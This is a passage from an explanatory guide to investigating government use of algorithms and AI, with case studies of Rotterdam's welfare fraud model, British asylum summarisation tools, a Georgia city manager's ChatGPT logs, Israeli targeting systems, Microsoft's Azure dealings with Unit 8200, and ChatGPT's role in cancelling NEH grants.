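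*How We Did It* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), Lighthouse Reports' account of its investigation into European welfare algorithms, rates records by how hard they are to get. The table combines those ratings with what each record can show. Lighthouse did not rate training slides, logs or prompts.

| Record | What it can show | Lighthouse's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker handbook or user guide | What staff see on the screen and what they must do with a score | Easy |
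| Data protection or privacy impact assessment | The tool's purpose, the data it uses and the risks the office expected | Easy |
| Training slides and attendance lists | Which teams were due to use the tool, and when | Not rated |
| Performance evaluation | Pilot dates, number of cases, error rates | Medium |
| Usage logs | Which branches used the tool on which days; case use, if the entries have claim numbers | Not rated |
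| Prompts and chat histories | What staff or developers told a language model to do | Not rated |
| Source code and model file | Exactly which system it was, and how it scores people | Hard |
| Training data | Whose past cases the model learned from | Very hard |

Lighthouse usually began by asking the press office a few questions, such as what any fraud-prediction system was called and whether it used machine learning. The answers also gave its reporters a sense of how cooperative the agency would be. If the agency seemed unhelpful, they requested technical documents first and the code later. An agency that wants to delay can call a long request too broad. A series of small requests also gives the reporters something to publish even if the agency refuses the code.

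A reporter is unlikely to get a log entry about a named claimant, because privacy law protects it, but the claimant can often get it herself. Lighthouse asked people on welfare in Rotterdam to request their own risk scores, and the variables behind them, under the EU's data protection law. This let the reporters tell whether the city had used the algorithm or some other method to select a particular person for investigation. Of the requests described here, a claimant's request for her own data is the most direct way to establish whether a system was used in a particular case.

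### How officials refuse

In 2018 the American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman published a test of how well public records laws work for algorithms. They sent 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive programs, and almost none of the replies gave enough information to judge the policy choices built into a program or how well it worked. Agencies and companies made overbroad trade secrecy claims, but the professors concluded that a bigger obstacle was that agencies had often never written or received the records that would explain the software.

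If an office replies "No records held", it may have no such tool, or it may have one that nobody documented. It may also know the tool by another name, or the supplier may hold the papers. The requester can ask which units the office searched and what search terms it used, then repeat the request with the product name from the contract. If the office claims a trade secret, the requester can ask for the document with the secret parts blacked out, since the need to protect a pricing formula doesn't justify withholding a user guide.

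Refusals on security grounds are harder to challenge, because officials can say that explaining the danger would itself be dangerous. In its press release *New report*, the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group accuses officials of routinely invoking national security to block requests about AI in the immigration system. Welfare offices make a milder version of this argument, saying that fraudsters would game the system if they knew how it worked.

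A refusal can still be informative. An office that withholds a specific document because releasing it would cause harm confirms that the document exists. If an office refuses to release the prompt for its summarising tool, for example, the tool uses a prompt and is almost certainly a language model. A refusal on grounds of cost is much less informative, since a badly organised archive is expensive to search whatever it contains.

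### How Lighthouse Reports got the Rotterdam model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank people on welfare by their estimated risk of fraud. Accenture, a consultancy, helped build it. The model calculated each person's score from 315 inputs, and the city referred the highest scorers for investigation, an average of about 1,000 people a year.

Lighthouse Reports sent more than a hundred records requests in eight European countries, and Rotterdam was the most open from the start. According to Lighthouse, the city's first reply included the source code for training the model, the list of variables, performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. It did not include the trained model, so the reporters knew what went into a score but could not calculate one.

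Rotterdam argued that fraudsters could game the system if the file became public. The reporters answered that most of the inputs were things people can hardly change, and that the most influential one was age. They negotiated with officials while the formal appeal went on, and filed new requests whenever the city stopped responding. The city backed out of each deal, including an offer to let them run tests on the real data in its basement, on a computer with no network connection.

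When an independent committee heard the appeal in September 2022, its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF, which suggests how new such requests were. A few days later, the city invited the reporters to a meeting and agreed to hand over the model file. The reporters believe they would never have got it through the formal procedure alone.

Rotterdam disclosed the training data by accident. It had refused to release the data on privacy grounds and sent a web page with charts of each variable instead. The page's code contained the real rows of data, without names or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed the mistake and reported it to its privacy officer.

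The effort took nearly two years, and no other agency gave Lighthouse as much. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) treats the success as an exception, and it did depend on an unusually open city, a persistent newsroom and a clerical error. The file established which system the city had used and let outsiders test it. It could not show whom the city had investigated because of a score, so the reporters also needed the welfare recipients' own data requests.

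### Two AI tools in British asylum decisions

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has two AI tools for asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in other countries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports what the group learned about the tools in six months. Two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, helped by tabling eleven written questions and writing two letters to the minister. The group also drew on two ministers' replies and six responses to freedom-of-information requests. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, counts ten requests in all and says the Home Office refused five on grounds of cost.

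A minister has to answer a written parliamentary question on the record, but the question's wording affects how much outsiders learn. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces a detailed answer to an April 2026 question about accuracy and error rates. The minister named both tools and gave the size of each pilot. In the ACS pilot, staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, and specialists removed 9 percent of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete.

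In June the same minister answered another question, which was only whether the department used AI to help determine asylum decisions. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that AI helps to analyse data and provides "insightful information", but he named no tool. He added that the Home Office did not use AI "to transcribe asylum interviews or other components of the asylum decision making process". Read literally, this rules out only transcription, though a hurried reader could take it as a denial that AI had any part in the process.

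People can also learn what to request from an answer in Parliament. In April the minister confirmed that officials had completed a data protection assessment and an equality assessment for each tool before the pilots, according to Parallel Parliament. After that, the Home Office could not plausibly reply that no such records existed. By October it had released redacted versions of the data protection assessments but refused to disclose the prompts. In June the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputed requests, upheld the Home Office's refusal to release records about the evaluation of the pilots. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Commissioner accepted two grounds, that the records concerned the formulation of policy and that someone had supplied information in confidence.

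The Home Office gave APS to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and ACS to all caseworkers from April 2026. The exact start date for ACS matters to applicants. The minister said on April 20 that ACS was not yet in operational use, so a decision made in the first half of that month could have involved ACS only if the decision was part of the pilot.

Open Rights Group goes further and says that the Home Office uses the tools "in every asylum decision", but its evidence is only that every caseworker has them. Caseworkers may not use them every time. The social workers in the Colorado trial did not record a score in every case where they could view one, and some British caseworkers may well prefer to read the transcript. Applicants can't easily find out whether the tools were used, because the Home Office does not tell them when it has used AI on their claims.

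The evidence on whether the summaries influence decisions is indirect. According to Illingworth, caseworkers in the pilot who had a summary got through the transcript 23 minutes faster on average than those without one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the summary changed how people read the evidence. It could also have changed some decisions, but nobody has published a comparison of outcomes. Alsherif and Deen point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the original source.

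According to a freedom-of-information response, specialists checked the quality of 203 summaries after the rollout and failed 45 of them, or 22 percent. Open Rights Group compares this with the 9 percent from the pilot, but the two checks may not have used the same test. A summary now fails if the specialist finds it useless for getting to know the case or scores its factual consistency at 2 or below. Illingworth notes that a summary can leave out the most important facts and still pass. Open Rights Group also says that the Home Office checked just 0.3 percent of all summaries, a figure that comes from dividing 203 by an estimated 70,000 cases in four months. The department has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, and the share was higher if caseworkers did not use the tool in every case.

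The group's documents identify the model as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the Home Office reaches through Microsoft. Illingworth found no published government document that names it. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) names an earlier model, GPT-4 from 2023. It also reports the department's reply that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only assist them. Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, which may partly explain its use of the word "every". But its central facts deserve more trust than the slogan, because ministers and officials admitted them against their own interest.

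### The Kingsland chat logs

In the autumn of 2026, Steven Hsieh, a reporter for the news site Transformer, sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 American local governments. He asked for transcripts of chatbot sessions that officials had used in writing laws. Some governments refused, citing legal privilege, and many were still searching when he published. A handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia (population about 20,000), sent an export of his entire ChatGPT history. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that the export contained 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026.

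Spell used a free ChatGPT account, so a search of Kingsland's contracts would have found no record of it. The logs contain almost everything that purchasing records lack. On December 23, 2025, he gave ChatGPT a set of data center rules proposed by another Georgia county and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland, and it produced a draft in under a minute. The city council passed the ordinance 3–0 less than three months later. Before the vote, one member praised the work but admitted not knowing who had done it.

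The prompt and the draft are direct evidence that Kingsland used ChatGPT for this ordinance. They are also unusually good evidence of its influence on the text, because anyone can compare the county's rules, ChatGPT's draft and the final ordinance to see where the wording came from. Transformer did so and concluded that ChatGPT had written and edited most of the document. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that the ordinance allowed large data centers in a "heavy industrial" zone, which Kingsland's code does not have. The mistake suggests that nobody checked the text closely against the city's own rules. It is less clear whether the council would have passed a different ordinance without ChatGPT, since Spell could have adapted the county's rules by hand. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports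 that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

An exported chat history is weakest as evidence of which model an official used. Over those three years, the name "ChatGPT" covered a succession of models, and free accounts offered only some of them. An export also omits any chats the user has already deleted. A full history is still much better evidence than screenshots, because an official who chooses which chats to photograph can leave out the embarrassing ones. Spell's export included a request to reword an email "without sound like we broke the law", after the city had passed an ordinance without a public hearing. He maintains that the city may not have needed one.

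Earlier requests in Washington state had shown that officials' chatbot logs can be obtained. A reporter there got thousands of pages from local governments, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes mostly mundane uses, such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. Proof that an official uses a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it shaped any particular decision.

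The law on chat logs varies from state to state. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* concludes that in North Carolina both the prompts and the replies are public records if an official used the chatbot for work. In California, the City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tells staff to create a separate account for city business and to record each use of generative AI on a form. A request for the completed forms would show which employees to ask about. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Guidelines for state entities when using Generative AI*, however, recommends that state agencies regularly clear chats to protect privacy, so the chats may already be deleted if a request arrives a year after the decision.

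## Leaks and insider testimony

Kingsland's city manager handed over his chat history because a reporter asked for it. Armies, intelligence agencies and software companies seldom release records on request, so outsiders learn much of what they know about these institutions' systems from employees who leak documents or agree to talk. Insiders can sometimes reveal things that no contract would show, such as whether analysts looked at anything besides a score. But outsiders first have to establish that a leaked document is genuine, or that the person was in a position to know.

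### Authenticating a document

Suppose someone anonymously sends the reporter at the benefits office a set of slides titled "Claim scoring: northern branches". The file may have metadata, hidden fields that record details such as who created it, when, and with what program. If the slides are dated January but the metadata gives a creation date in May, after the first articles about the tool, they may be fake. Matching metadata is only weak evidence that the slides are real, because anyone can edit it. Real slides may also have no metadata, because a careful source will delete it before sending the file.

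The reporter can also check whether the job titles, branch names and file numbers in the slides are ones the office used in January, and whether the totals add up. These checks catch careless forgers, but not a former employee who holds a grudge and has a copy of the office template.

A better test is to compare the slides with facts from other sources that a forger could not have looked up. The supplier's name proves little if it was in the award notice. But suppose the slides give the number of claims in the pilot as 12,418, and three months later the office releases the same number in reply to a records request. A forger would have been very unlikely to guess it, so the match is very strong evidence that the slides are genuine.

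People named in a leaked document may confirm part of it while denying the rest. The Guardian obtained internal Microsoft papers about a meeting in late 2021 between the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Yossi Sariel, who then led Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic spying unit. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a Microsoft spokesperson disputed what the meeting was about and said Nadella attended for only ten minutes. But the spokesperson also dated the meeting to November 2021, so Microsoft's own account confirms that it took place.

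A leaked record can be authentic and still be inaccurate. AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a republished newspaper investigation, quotes intelligence sources who said that the army's Southern Command kept an inaccurate database with an inflated count of dead militants. The investigation also describes a battalion in Rafah that killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as "terrorists", although an officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed.

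### Grading what insiders say

The caseworker who used a score and the engineer who installed the model each know only part of what happened. A manager who heard about the tool in a meeting may sound better informed than either of them despite having seen nothing firsthand. The reporter therefore has to ask each source how they know each thing they claim.

Intelligence services grade reports using a notation often called the Admiralty code. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

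| Letter | The source is | Number | The information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

The analyst chooses the letter and the number separately, because a person's honesty doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. An F means only that the source has no track record, which is the case for most whistleblowers the first time they talk to a reporter. The number can change from one sentence to the next, so the caseworker might get a 2 for "I looked at the score first" and a 4 for "head office knew it was biased". A claim gets a 1 only if an independent source confirms it, and a second newspaper that interviewed the same caseworker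 doesn't count.

Readers usually have to grade a source lower than the reporter would. A reporter who has met the caseworker and seen a staff pass might choose B, but readers who don't know the caseworker's name must choose F and judge the reporter instead.

### Lavender and Gospel

In 2023, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to pick out buildings in Gaza to bomb. The Conversation recounts their claim that the system generated targets "almost automatically" and quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". A second investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), reported on April 3, 2024 that the army had used another system, called Lavender, to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination.

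Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had all been involved in using AI systems to identify targets during the war, according to the Guardian's account, which Ednews reposted. One who used Lavender described spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day and adding nothing but "a stamp of approval". This officer operated the system, saw its output and admitted to conduct that could bring disgrace or prosecution. Another source told Abraham they had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Both are good witnesses to their own decisions, but they could not know how carefully colleagues on other shifts or in other commands were working.

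The numbers in the report are harder to assess. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) notes that four of the sources put the number of people Lavender had marked at 37,000. An officer who reviews one name at a time does not see a total, so each of the four must have run a query, read a document or heard the figure from somebody. If they all heard it at the same briefing, they count as one source. The report also put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent. A reviewer would know that only if someone had checked a sample by hand and passed on the result. A reader might grade the officer's 20-second figure as F2 and the two statistics as F3.

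The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. The IDF also denied using AI to identify operatives. A database match is not AI in the sense used here, so if the reply is complete, Abraham's subtitle wrongly calls Lavender an AI targeting system. Lavender would still be an automated system used in choosing targets, which the IDF did not dispute. Elliott observes that the IDF also did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, it instead pointed to its rules, under which analysts "must conduct independent examinations".

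Elliott thinks both sides may be telling the truth. The military describes what the tools were for and how the process was meant to work, while the officers describe what people did with the tools in the first weeks of the war. That is a plausible account of the human review, but it does not settle whether Lavender learned from data. Elliott calls Lavender "supervised classification", a kind of machine learning. Yet his example, a filter for men of fighting age with some connection to Hamas, could equally be a fixed rule that an analyst wrote.

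Earlier official remarks make the denial about AI hard to accept as a general statement. In November 2023 the IDF acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The Conversation recalls that an Israeli intelligence official boasted in 2021 of winning a first "AI war", after an earlier round of fighting in Gaza. A week after the Lavender report, the Guardian described a video of a 2023 talk in which a Unit 8200 colonel explained how machine learning could use a few known members of an armed group to find the rest. These speakers were advertising their work, and the 2021 remark and the talk predate the war. The remarks are strong evidence that the military had such technology, but only weak evidence of how it used Lavender in October 2023.

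Other newsrooms added less evidence than the volume of coverage suggests. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts itself, noted that +972 had shared them with the Guardian. The Guardian's editors could look for weaknesses and put questions to the army, but both investigations rest on the same six people. (The anonymous sources on the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raise the same problem.) Separate Associated Press reporting, which Fortune carried in 2025, found that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could cross-check with its own AI-enabled targeting systems. This supports the claim that such systems exist, but not the 20-second figure.

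Sceptics make several good points. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia for the British defence think tank, calls the facts in +972's reporting "contentious" and says that nobody can fully check them without access to the IDF's systems. Sylvia adds that it is unknown whether the military used machine learning to plan strikes or to hit targets that appeared at short notice. A former military lawyer named Cox, commenting under Elliott's article, warns that unnamed sources may be biased or badly informed, and that not every target file needs a lawyer's review. Officers who agree to talk to a magazine critical of the war may well be more troubled by what they saw than those who refuse, so the six should not be assumed to be typical, but this does little to undermine their accounts of their own work.

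Sylvia nevertheless concludes that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up targeting, partly because it struck so many targets. Elliott makes a similar argument from the air force's announcement that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an army with a large bank of old targets can strike quickly for a week without any AI. Sylvia also writes that the IDF apparently moved to more short-notice strikes as it ran out of banked targets. The pace does support the claim that reviews were hasty, whatever tool proposed the targets.

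| Question | How well supported | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Very well | The IDF's own description of Lavender, and their November 2023 statement |
| Deployment | Well | Six officers who used AI targeting systems during the war |
| Case use | Well for many unnamed targets, poorly for any particular strike | Officers' accounts of their own work |
| Influence | Fairly well for some reviewers in the first weeks, but on few voices | The officer who spent 20 seconds per target, against the IDF's written rules |
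| Identity | Poorly | The names are public, but not the method, the settings or the versions |

The officers' accounts do not help a family in Gaza find out whether Lavender marked a relative who died in a particular strike. The family would need the target file or an officer who remembered the name.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Israeli intelligence also used commercial software, and a supplier's records can be easier to reach than an army's. By early 2025, news reports and employee protests had led Microsoft to investigate whether the Israeli military was using its AI services and its cloud platform, Azure, to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found "no evidence to date" of such harm. It acknowledged that its reviews did not cover what customers do with its software on their own servers, which it cannot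 see, or the defence ministry's government cloud, which other vendors supported.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. They reported that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls into a separate area of Azure. The documents suggested that by July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes.

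Microsoft replied that it had never known of any such surveillance. After publication, the IDF said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. That was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the defence ministry with cloud and AI services.

Nine days after the articles appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, because the articles had made "additional and precise" allegations. The lawyers examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. On September 25 the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith announced that the company had disabled some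 services to a unit of the ministry. The evidence was in Microsoft's own records, but the first reviewers had either missed it or thought it unimportant, and it was identified only after a leak showed where to look.

Smith confirmed the storage and the AI services but not what was in the files, and some coverage overstated what he had confirmed. *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP story carried by SecurityWeek, reported that the review had found the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. The claim that the recordings helped plan airstrikes still depends on the three intelligence sources.

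Microsoft's decision to withdraw the services is also evidence for the story. In 2023 the company had expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and companies rarely give up that much money over a story they believe is false. But engineers were disrupting its events, and 60 investors had demanded a review of how it monitored customers. Microsoft might have withdrawn the services to end the pressure, even if it doubted some details.

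A cloud company's records show how much storage a customer rents, in which country, which AI services it pays for and what its staff ask the company's engineers to build. They don't show what a file contains or why somebody opened it. Microsoft could not see software on the military's own machines, and it had promised not to look at what the military kept on Azure. Smith wrote that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The value of a vendor's "no evidence", like that of Centcom's "no indication", depends on how good the search was.

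It also matters who in the company is speaking. Hasnain's *'A million calls an hour'* quotes a Guardian passage saying that documents suggest Microsoft engineers understood the data would include audio files. Some staff in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, appear to have known what the unit wanted the files for. Employees with a foreign security clearance may not be free to tell their own managers what they know, so head office could have been unaware of something a team in Israel understood well.

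Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with Covington's findings unchanged. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promised closer review of national security contracts and of how the company oversees employees' clearances in some countries. The Decoder objected that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data.

A newer leak has been better checked. In December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch privacy regulator to act against Microsoft over Al-Munasseq, an Israeli army app that Palestinians must use to get travel permits. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that the groups relied on evidence from a whistleblower. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that Amnesty International's Security Lab examined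 the material and found that servers in the Netherlands consistently handled the app's requests, for functions ranging from surveillance to logging in. The regulator therefore doesn't have to rely on the whistleblower alone to establish where the app runs. The groups' further claim, that the app passes data to Israeli intelligence, needs other evidence.

### How genuine leaks mislead

Planning papers are easy to mistake for descriptions of practice, and the Microsoft leak contained both. The servers held 11,500 terabytes of data, while Unit 8200 discussed plans to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure and increase what it stored there tenfold. The Guardian's headline figure, "a million calls an hour", was the project's goal, according to Israeli sources. Nobody has published a measurement of how many calls the unit actually stored.

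Conversions can mislead in the same way. The reports equate the 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio. The figure covers data from the whole Israeli military, and +972 says it is impossible to tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. The 200 million hours therefore illustrate size, but a reader could easily mistake them for a count of recorded conversations.

People exaggerate in sales material because they want someone to buy. Microsoft staff described the partnership internally as "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure. On the Israeli side, one intelligence source said that "cloud" and "Microsoft" were buzzwords for Sariel, who had won a huge budget by selling the project to his superiors as the solution to their problem. Slides from either side would be good evidence of what people promised, but to establish what the system did, a reporter would want server records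 or testimony from an analyst who had used it.

People also choose what to leak. Suppose an employee at the benefits office sends the reporter ten emails in which caseworkers stopped payments because of a score. The office may have another 200 in which caseworkers overruled the score, and the employee may not have thought them worth sending. Asking for every email from one week would give a fairer sample. It also helps if the sources disagree. Several of +972's sources on the Azure project defended it and said it had saved Israeli lives, so the investigation did not depend only on people who wanted to stop the project.

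### What reporters have to leave out

Details that would help readers judge a source's reliability would often also identify the source. "An officer who reviewed Lavender's output on night shifts in October" might fit only three people, and the army has the duty roster. The reporter will probably write "an intelligence officer" instead, so readers can't tell whether the source operated the system or only heard about it. Reporters can usually say safely whether the source used the system personally and how many sources support each claim.

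Publishing the original file can expose the source. Some colour printers add faint dots that encode the machine's serial number and the time of printing, and an organisation hunting for a leaker can give each recipient a slightly different wording. Newsrooms therefore often print retyped extracts, which outsiders can't authenticate. A second newsroom or a technical expert can examine the original in confidence, and their opinion is useful, though the public has to take it on trust.

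Publication can also put evidence out of reach. BHRRC, a centre that tracks companies' human rights records, reproduces a Guardian report that Unit 8200 appeared to move the intercepted calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August 2025 articles. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. A Dutch investigator starting that September could still have asked Microsoft for its billing records, but would probably have found no recordings.

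## Evidence from court cases

Once a lawsuit reaches discovery, an agency or company has much less choice than a leaker about which documents to hand over, even when they hurt its case. A leaker can also stop answering questions at any time. But many lawsuits end before discovery, and much of the news coverage comes from the early stages, before anything has been proved.

### What a lawsuit can compel

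If the claimant whose payment stopped in March could sue the benefits office under the rules of the US federal courts, her lawyers could demand the score log, the caseworker's emails and the supplier's release notes. They could also question the caseworker under oath in a deposition, outside the courtroom, about when the caseworker opened the score and what the file already contained by then. A deliberate lie would be perjury. If they wanted testimony from the office itself, it would have to choose a witness and prepare that person to testify to whatever it could reasonably find out, so it could not send a press officer who had only spoken to a colleague.

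A cheaper option is a request for admission, a written statement that the other side must admit or deny, such as "The tool gave this claim a score before March 9." If the office admits it, that establishes for the lawsuit that the tool was used on the claim. If the office doesn't reply within 30 days, the rules normally treat the statement as admitted. The office can answer that it doesn't know, but only after a reasonable inquiry. Centcom had no such duty to inquire when it told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether the al-Rawi strike was one of the 85.

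Suits over a federal agency's decision usually involve less discovery than other suits. The judge reviews the administrative record, and there are normally no depositions, because courts presume that the agency has included the right documents. But the agency compiles the record itself, so an official who leaves out a chatbot log, or doesn't know it exists, can make it look as if no software was involved in the decision.

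### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, archives, museums and books. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued that May.

Nothing in the cancellation letter suggested that AI had been used. The version dated April 1 cited the President's agenda and the agency's priorities, and it carried the name of Michael McDonald, acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities. Judge Colleen McMahon had none of the details about ChatGPT when she temporarily blocked the cancellations later that year.

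The government's administrative record contained 27 documents, all from NEH. None of them explained who had picked the grants or how. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete because it should include everything the decision-makers had "directly or indirectly considered". She ordered the government to complete it and allowed discovery. About 3,700 more documents followed, and the lawyers questioned four officials under oath in January 2026.

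McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on May 7, 2026, reconstructs the events. NEH staff had already rated grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. On March 12, 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had any background in the humanities or grant-making.

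Fox had by then searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "gay", "BIPOC", "indigenous", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". This keyword search was an automated system that helped to select grants, but it was not AI.

Fox then pasted the short description of each project into ChatGPT. His prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told the model to answer yes or no, with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. The exhibit list in ACLS (2026) gives the number of descriptions as 1,162, which matches the opinion's citation of rows 2 to 1,163 of Fox's spreadsheet.

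Many of the answers were strange. ChatGPT classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as related to DEI because the work celebrated the period's architecture and culture. It did the same for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments and for discussions of Chinese American veterans, but not for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature.

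ChatGPT did not supply every DEI label. According to ACLS, Fox simply marked as DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged. The 1,057 grants that McMahon says the government cancelled as DEI probably include both these and the ones ChatGPT labelled. She gives no separate count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers, so the evidence does not support saying that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 grants, still less that it cancelled 1,400.

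McDonald testified that he had not known about the use of ChatGPT and did not think AI was a suitable tool for choosing which grants to end. DOGE staff had written the letters, typed his signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. If a reporter had asked him in April 2025 whether AI had helped select the grants, he could have truthfully answered "not to my knowledge". NEH's chief information officer wrote to one group of grantees that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

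### What the evidence proved

It is about as certain as outside evidence can make it that ChatGPT was used on individual grants. The spreadsheet shows the text of each description Fox submitted and the answer he received. Fox explained under oath how he had produced the spreadsheet. The government also admitted, in its written responses to the plaintiffs' list of facts, that ChatGPT had answered "Yes" for specific grants and that the spreadsheet contained the quoted explanations.

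The system's identity is much less clear, because the opinion refers to the tool only as "ChatGPT" and never gives a model or version. The prompt is also slightly uncertain. The version in ACLS's list ends by telling the model not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". McMahon's version lacks that instruction, and some of the answers she quotes contain those phrases. Fox may have added the instruction partway through, or ChatGPT may not have followed it. Either way, anyone repeating the exercise would need the original chats, and might get different answers from a newer model.

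There is strong evidence that ChatGPT influenced the labels and the official reasons. Fox copied its explanations word for word into the lists he used to select grants. He called its answers an "intermediary step", but McMahon found that neither Fox nor the government could name one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. On April 1 McDonald asked DOGE to keep funding any project whose explanation showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Cavanaugh also testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the "keep" list.

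It is much harder to show that a particular grant would have survived without ChatGPT. The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and the government spared only about 40 from the same period. If all 1,057 grants marked as DEI were among the 1,477, about 420 of the 460 unmarked grants were cancelled too.

420 / 460 ≈ 91 percent

All of the grants labeled DEI were therefore canceled, compared with about 91 percent of the unmarked grants. The comparison is rough, partly because NEH staff applied some of the labels and the unmarked grants were not a random sample. But it suggests that most of the grants ChatGPT flagged would have been canceled anyway.

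The dates suggest the same thing. On March 12, the day before NEH sent over its staff's ratings, Cavanaugh emailed McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants and wrote that the unspent money could "presumably be clawed back". Fox used ChatGPT later, on grants the staff had rated "N/A". The plaintiffs' own brief, ACLS's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), argues that the two men began with DEI and then extended the cancellations to every remaining Biden-era grant they thought out of line with the administration's priorities. The opinion does not settle whether they would have gone that far anyway or were persuaded to by the long DEI list. If they would have, ChatGPT changed the paperwork for most grantees but not the outcome. If the list persuaded them, ChatGPT may have influenced even the cancellation of grants for which it had answered "No".

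Fox's agreement with some of the labels also makes ChatGPT's influence harder to establish. He testified that ChatGPT had been right about a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, and about another on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction. He would probably have labelled both as DEI himself. ChatGPT's influence is much clearer in the label for the old house in Albany, which he was very unlikely to have connected with DEI on his own.

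The legal question was why the government had cancelled the grants, so McMahon did not have to work out what would have happened without ChatGPT. She wrote that it made no difference whether a label was correct, because a labelled grant was marked for termination. She found that the government had cancelled the 1,057 grants solely for their perceived link to DEI, but elsewhere she treated their Biden-era origin as a ground for cancelling all the grants in the case. Both can be sound legal findings about motive, but neither is an estimate of how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT.

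### Whose classification was it?

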